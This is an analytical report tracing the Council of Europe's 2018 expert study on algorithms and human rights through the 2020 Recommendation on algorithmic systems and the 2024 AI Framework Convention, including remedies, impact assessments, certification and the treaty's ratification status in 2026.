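The study twice used the car emissions scandal as its example of failed accountability. The example does not fit very well, because Volkswagen knew what its software did. The company had programmed engines to recognise a laboratory test and run more cleanly during it. The cars had also passed official approval tests. The case is good evidence that regulators should examine software under realistic conditions, but it is of little use for understanding situations where developers and users each lack some of the relevant information.

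Article 13 of the European Convention guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority to anyone whose rights have been violated. The committee took this to include a reasoned decision on the individual case. It said a company may let software handle the first response to a complaint, but the user must then be able to ask for a higher internal review and, if still dissatisfied, go to court. The court requirement is stricter than the opening of the same section, where the committee accepted non-judicial remedies such as national human rights institutions. It also goes beyond the wording of Article 13, which does not say that the national authority must be a court.

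The committee's evidence was about how companies handle complaints. YouTube removed a video of a European Parliament debate on torture, but restored it within hours after a member of the parliament complained, and Google apologised publicly. The committee doubted that ordinary users receive the same attention. It reported that many people may have to complain about a post before the software refers it to a human, so a single user with a good case could wait indefinitely for a review. Victims of secret surveillance are even worse off, because they do not know they have anything to complain about.

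### Ethics as a way to avoid regulation

The committee noticed how often people in this debate spoke of "ethics", and suspected that some of them, whom it did not name, were making a "tactical move" to escape strict regulation. Another possible explanation, it said, was that the debate needed deeper thought about how different kinds of norms fit together. The committee also relied on ethics in its own advice. It suggested professional codes for data engineers, or licences like those for doctors and lawyers, and listed the standards for ethical system design that the engineering association IEEE was writing.

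In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) gave the example of a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who stressed the company's ethical conduct at a conference while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. The European Commission was planning ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it did not instead call for implementing those rights, which, unlike voluntary guidelines, people can enforce in court. He proposed minimum criteria for a serious ethics framework, including outside participation, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law.

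Wagner also complained that people increasingly portrayed states and regulation as a problem. His own drafts for the committee had treated direct regulation largely as a problem too. The positions are compatible, since the drafts were mainly about rules for writing software, but his emphasis had changed.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that the backlash against companies' shallow use of ethics had led critics to trivialise moral philosophy as well. Bietti's criticism applies only partly to Wagner, who acknowledged that many ethicists do careful work. It applies more strongly to the committee's remark, because the committee did not explain how to tell a serious ethical proposal from a tactical one.

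### The nine conclusions

The study ends with nine numbered conclusions, here in shortened form:

1. Public bodies and independent organisations should support research on the human rights, ethical and legal effects of algorithmic decisions.
2. Public bodies should take responsibility for decisions they base on algorithms, and people harmed by such decisions should have redress. Authorities should assess the effects on human rights before they use these systems in any area of public administration.
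3. Technological developments need close monitoring, especially around elections. Governments could try experimental regulation if they track its effects.
4. Information campaigns should help the public understand algorithms. Institutions that use them should explain their procedures, and the industry should draw attention to possible bias.
5. Certification and auditing should check whether systems comply with human rights. Developers should consider human rights and ethics from the design stage and assess risks more thoroughly.
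6. States should not impose a general obligation on internet intermediaries to monitor information by automated means.
7. Public bodies should develop specific standards with the regulators of sectors such as insurance, banking and online trade.
8. New institutions and networks should analyse different forms of algorithmic decision-making.
9. The Council of Europe should continue its work and develop standard-setting instruments to guide member states.

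The demand for impact assessments is the most far-reaching. It has no risk threshold, and the committee's broad definition of an algorithm would cover a simple program that sorts benefit applications as well as one that predicts crime. But the committee did not say who should carry out the assessment, whether the public may read it, or what an authority must do if the result is bad. An assessment made only before use will also go out of date if the system keeps learning. In chapter IV, the committee noted only that companies "can" make such assessments. This is surprisingly weak given its warning that power was shifting towards the operators of algorithms, public or private.

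Certification raises the same problem that made the committee sceptical of licensing. An auditor needs a standard, and the committee acknowledged that how to measure the quality of automated decisions still needed discussion. An auditor of COMPAS would have had to choose between ProPublica's measure of fairness and the developer's. Standards for particular sectors could settle such choices case by case, so the seventh conclusion is more important than its brief wording suggests.

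The rule against general monitoring is the only outright prohibition. The committee objected that such monitoring infringes users' privacy and discourages people from speaking freely. The rule restricts only governments, so a platform may still decide to scan everything its users post. It also does not prevent a state from ordering a company to remove a particular unlawful post.

The ninth conclusion asks for instruments "for guidance", which suggests a Recommendation more than a binding treaty.

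All this is compatible with restraint if the committee meant that states should not dictate how people write software, since they could still demand assessments, audits and redress when someone uses it. This is probably the best reading, and it agrees with the committee's view that scrutiny should focus on decision-making processes. But the committee never stated it clearly, and did not say whether certification would be compulsory. Compulsory certification would closely resemble the licensing it doubted could spread to other fields, and a voluntary scheme would leave out the companies with most to hide. In chapter V, the committee also insisted that governments must be able to step in when industry standards fail. This chapter is bolder than the one before it, perhaps because the experts decided late to end with concrete proposals.

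The boldest statement in chapter V is that automation should not take place in key areas where it is inappropriate from a human rights perspective. The committee didn't name any such areas or offer a test for identifying them. It could have derived one from its own argument about remedies: the state should not let a system decide when a person has a right to a reasoned individual decision and nobody can give reasons for what the system did.

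## From the study to the 2020 Recommendation and the AI treaty, 2018–2026

The guidance instrument the committee had asked for came in April 2020, when the Committee of Ministers adopted a Recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. A binding AI treaty followed in 2024. Both texts share ideas with the study. But the Recommendation does not mention the study, and the drafters could have found many of the same ideas elsewhere, such as in data protection law or the United Nations principles on business and human rights, both of which the Recommendation cites.

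### The Recommendation on intermediaries

MSI-NET's other text became official policy first. The ministers adopted it on 7 March 2018, the month the study appeared, as the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018). Perkal of the University of Amsterdam reported that the experts had finalised the draft recommendation on 19 September 2017, at the same meeting where they worked through the study's conclusions.

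The 2018 Recommendation on internet intermediaries has a broader rule against general monitoring than the study, which covered only monitoring by automated means. In clause 1.3.5, the ministers advised authorities not to impose a general duty on companies to monitor content, "directly or indirectly", whether by software or by people. They also advised against any request or joint scheme that might lead to general monitoring. Without a ban on indirect pressure, a government could avoid the rule by threatening fines so high that a platform scans everything to be safe. The ministers called for proportionate sanctions in a separate clause.

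The ministers also adopted the committee's position on informal pressure. Authorities should not press companies "through non-legal means", and should normally get an order from a court or an independent authority before demanding that a company restrict content. When a state notifies a company of a post, it should have assessed for itself whether the post is illegal. A national police force that followed this advice could not simply report that a post breaks a platform's terms of service, as Europol's unit did. (Europol itself is an EU agency, and the Recommendation addresses member states.)

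This overlap is poor evidence that the study influenced anyone, since the same 13 experts wrote both texts at the same time.

### MSI-AUT and its drafts

The best evidence of the study's influence is the mandate of MSI-AUT, the expert committee that took over the follow-up. According to the Council of Europe's *MSI-AUT Committee of experts on Human Rights Dimensions of automated data processing*, the committee's task was to prepare a possible standard-setting instrument "on the basis of the study". The study was therefore the official starting point for the 2020 Recommendation, though the new experts did not have to agree with it.

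MSI-AUT's other work included a study of defamation law. The Council lists two of its results that are closer to the subject of algorithms: a Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, which the Committee of Ministers adopted on 13 February 2019, and a report by the legal scholar Karen Yeung on what advanced digital technologies mean for the concept of responsibility.

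Both subjects reappear in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020). On manipulation, the ministers asked states to prohibit experiments designed to deceive or exploit people. States and companies should run other experiments likely to affect human rights significantly only after an impact assessment and with the participants' consent. By this standard, Facebook would have needed its users' consent for its 2010 voting experiment if the likely effects counted as significant. On responsibility, MSI-NET had left open whether developers or buyers should be liable. In 2020 the ministers still wrote of "existing responsibility gaps" and asked for more research, so they evidently did not think Yeung's report had settled the question.

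MSI-AUT's first draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers to member States*, is dated 12 November 2018. The experts referred to more than a dozen earlier treaties, Recommendations and guidelines, but not to the study. Unlike the study, the texts they listed had official standing, which may explain the omission.

The wording of the first draft suggests that MSI-AUT had read the study closely. MSI-NET had proposed that companies disclose the average and standard deviation of their systems' results. MSI-AUT's draft asked companies to test their systems for "possible standard deviations of the results produced", an unusual phrase in a human rights text. The adopted version omits the phrase.

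In other places, the new experts departed from the study. MSI-NET had doubted that quality control from manufacturing would work for algorithms in general, while MSI-AUT suggested that regulators could learn from the rules for medicines, machinery and food. The final Recommendation also omitted that suggestion, along with a demand that relevant technology developed with public funds be open source. The experts had also proposed a right to obfuscation, which would let people feed misleading information to systems that track them. The ministers kept a weaker version, accepting such efforts as a valid way for people to control their own data but allowing states to restrict them by law.

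Under the experts' last draft for the Council of Europe, *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, states should not buy a system if trade secrecy would frustrate a meaningful impact assessment. In the adopted text, secrecy "should not inhibit" an effective assessment, but the ministers attached no consequence if it does. A court administration that wanted to buy a risk score with a secret formula, like COMPAS, would have had to look for another product under the experts' rule if the secrecy defeated the assessment. The adopted text has a general clause on refusing opaque systems, but it applies only where opacity makes human control and oversight impractical.

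Some late changes weakened the text, but others strengthened it. The adopted version omits the experts' statement that many systems could hardly harm an individual and therefore created no obligations on that account. It also adds "prediction" to the list of judicial uses that require great care, which would cover software like the program that predicted Strasbourg judgments.

### How the 2020 Recommendation compares with the study

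The ministers adopted the Recommendation on 8 April 2020. It concerns algorithmic systems, meaning applications that use one or more algorithms to sort, infer, recommend or decide, among other tasks. This definition fits the study's argument that an algorithm matters for human rights only once someone applies it. The ministers gave more detailed advice than the study did on most subjects in its conclusions.

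| Subject | The study (2018) | The Recommendation (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Before use, in any area of public administration | Before purchase, during development and throughout use; mandatory for all high-risk systems (B.5.1–5.2) |
| Unfavourable assessments | No instructions | Public authorities should not use a system if they cannot mitigate significant risks (B.5.4) |
| Certification and testing | Certification and audits for compliance with human rights | Certification of data sets and models; tests before, during and after deployment; suspension if serious problems remain (B.3.2–3.3) |
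| Public awareness | Information campaigns, and explanations from institutions that use algorithms | Awareness of what systems can do, including manipulation; digital literacy adapted to different groups (B.1.3) |
| Research | Support for research on human rights, ethical and legal effects | Similar support, plus research on accountability and protection for researchers (B.6.4) |
| Areas closed to automation | "Key areas", none of them named | Refusal of certain dangerous or opaque systems (A.15); public debate about which public services to exclude (B.5.7) |

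The largest improvement is in impact assessments, for which MSI-NET had not set a procedure. Under the Recommendation, states and the companies they hire should carry out the assessments, and independent experts should review those for high-risk systems. States should publish the assessments they make or commission. Assessments continue while a system is in use, so they can also detect problems that appear only after the system has learned from new data.

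Certification has advanced less. The Council of Europe text calls for tests against "state-of-the-art standards", including standards on unjustified discrimination, but does not specify which of the competing measures of fairness to use, so the dispute over COMPAS could recur in any audit.

The ministers supplied a test for deciding which areas should be closed to automation, which MSI-NET had not done. States should require that certain systems be refused where deploying them brings high risks of irreversible damage, or where their opacity makes human control and oversight impractical. The second condition is close to the test implied by MSI-NET's argument about remedies. Like MSI-NET, the ministers did not name any such areas. They left that to public debate.

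The study had left the causes of opacity unsettled. The ministers dealt with them better, accepting that opacity can be a design choice or result from the technique used. They wrote that systems are often opaque, "sometimes even deliberately", and that even a designer will often not know which information a system relies on.

### High risk, notice and the right to contest

Unlike the study, the Recommendation has a risk threshold. The ministers defined a use as "high risk" if it can have serious consequences for individuals, or if people have no alternative and an infringement of their rights is therefore particularly likely. Uses by private companies can meet this definition as easily as uses by public bodies.

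Suppose a city applying these rules wants to buy software that selects welfare claims for fraud investigations. Claimants cannot opt out, and a wrong suspicion may delay money they need for rent, so the use is probably high-risk. The city should assess the software before buying it, have independent experts review the assessment, and publish it. If tests show that the software selects far more claimants from one ethnic group without justification, and the city cannot correct this, it should not use the software. If it uses the software, it should tell claimants at the first contact that an algorithmic system is involved. A claimant who contests a decision should get a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision.

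Wagner had already recommended notice and the right to contest for content removals in the first draft of the study, before he dropped all ten recommendations. The published study did not include a general right to a decision made without automation. MSI-AUT may have found the idea in Wagner's old draft, in data protection law or in its own discussions, and the wording alone does not show which.

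The duty to give notice is a more distinctive resemblance. It covers decisions "taken or aided by" algorithmic systems, and MSI-NET had also treated semi-automated decisions much like automated ones. MSI-NET's work plausibly influenced this wording, which was already in MSI-AUT's first draft of November 2018, particularly since EU data protection law distinguishes between the two kinds of decision differently. Because notice helps little if the person reviewing a complaint has no time to disagree with the software, the ministers also asked for enough trained staff to review cases competently.

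### From restraint to precaution

One chapter of the Recommendation deals with companies. MSI-NET had noted only that companies "can" assess their effects on human rights. The ministers wrote that companies of any size "must exercise due diligence", although a small firm with a harmless product may need to do less. Companies should submit high-risk systems to regular independent review, give users access to human reviewers, and publish the number, type and outcomes of complaints. They should also give independent researchers, journalists and civil society groups access to relevant data, including data already marked for deletion. Such access would help with a recurring problem in the study, for which MSI-NET often had to rely on press reports because the companies held the evidence.

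The word "must" creates no new legal duty here, since the text as a whole is advice. A company may still have such duties under national law.

The general attitude to regulation also changed. MSI-NET had advised restraint until regulators knew more. In 2020 the ministers told states to take "a precautionary approach", which makes uncertainty about a dangerous system a reason to stop it. The two positions can't be reconciled by applying restraint only to the writing of software and precaution only to its use, because the Recommendation covers "design, development and ongoing deployment" throughout. The new experts based their work on the study but departed from it on this point.

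The ministers came closer to the study's suspicion of ethics as a substitute for regulation, though they were more polite. They called ethical guidelines "highly welcome" but added that such guidelines do not relieve states of their duties under the European Convention. Yet they also recommended "ethics labels or seals" for algorithmic systems, an idea absent from the corresponding clause in the experts' last draft. Such a label could easily become the sort of voluntary gesture that Wagner had criticised in 2018.

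Governments agreed in the Recommendation to review their measures regularly and report on them at home and within the Committee of Ministers, but they face no penalty for ignoring its advice.

### The AI treaty

The AI treaty is a Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike a Recommendation, it binds the states and organisations that ratify it, once it is in force. According to the Council of Europe, work on it began in 2019, when an ad hoc committee, CAHAI, was asked to examine whether such an instrument was feasible. CAHAI completed its feasibility study in 2020. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in 2022 and drafted the treaty.

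These dates make it unlikely that the study led to the Recommendation and then to the treaty in a simple chain, because CAHAI started before the ministers had adopted the Recommendation. A binding treaty also goes further than the guidance MSI-NET had asked for. The clearest connection between the study and the treaty is that the Council of Europe produced both. In its short account of how the treaty came about, the Council mentions neither the study nor the Recommendation. That account is unlikely to list every influence, but it does not support a direct link.

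The subject matter does overlap. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI systems respect principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must also ensure that relevant information about the systems is documented and available to affected people, in enough detail for them to challenge a decision made by an AI system or "based substantially on it". This again covers semi-automated decisions, at least those to which the system contributed substantially. People must be able to complain to a competent authority, and must be told when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human.

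The treaty also requires repeated assessments of risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In November 2024 the Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for carrying out these assessments. In 2020 the ministers had asked for common methods of this kind.

In some respects the binding treaty is less demanding than the advisory Recommendation. The ministers had recommended that public authorities not use a system whose significant risks they cannot mitigate. According to the Council of Europe's summary, the treaty requires mitigation measures and leaves authorities the option of bans or moratoria. The summary also lists procedural safeguards in general terms, without the Recommendation's right to obtain a non-automated decision. Binding rules are commonly weaker in this way because governments read a text more carefully when they will have to obey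 it.

The treaty's rules on companies are similarly cautious. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, a party can apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other measures that meet its aims. Norway chose the first option when it signed, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies through its own AI Act. A person refused a loan by an automated system may therefore have quite different protection in two countries that have joined the treaty.

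Parties also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. Research and development is also outside it, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The 2020 Recommendation has no such exemptions. Ordinary predictive policing should normally remain covered by the treaty, but an intelligence agency could invoke the national security exemption for secret surveillance, where MSI-NET had found that victims were least able to seek a remedy.

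A Conference of the Parties, made up of official representatives, will review how fully members carry out the treaty. It can issue findings and recommendations, but it is not a court. The European Court of Human Rights will continue to decide complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, including those about AI.

### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and had 21 signatories two years later, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Fifteen are Council of Europe member states, among them the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately. Of the Council's 46 members (Russia left in 2022), only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey are outside the EU and have not signed. The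 2020 Recommendation remains the more relevant text for these four because it addresses every member state without requiring a signature.

A signature alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. The EU became the first party when it ratified on 15 May 2026, at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. In September, participants at a conference in Zurich discussed how Switzerland might ratify. The EU was still the only party on 23 October, according to Overheid.nl.

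The treaty enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the organisation's Secretary General. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, since it is not a member state. In late October 2026, four more ratifications were still needed, so the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027 even if all four had come immediately.
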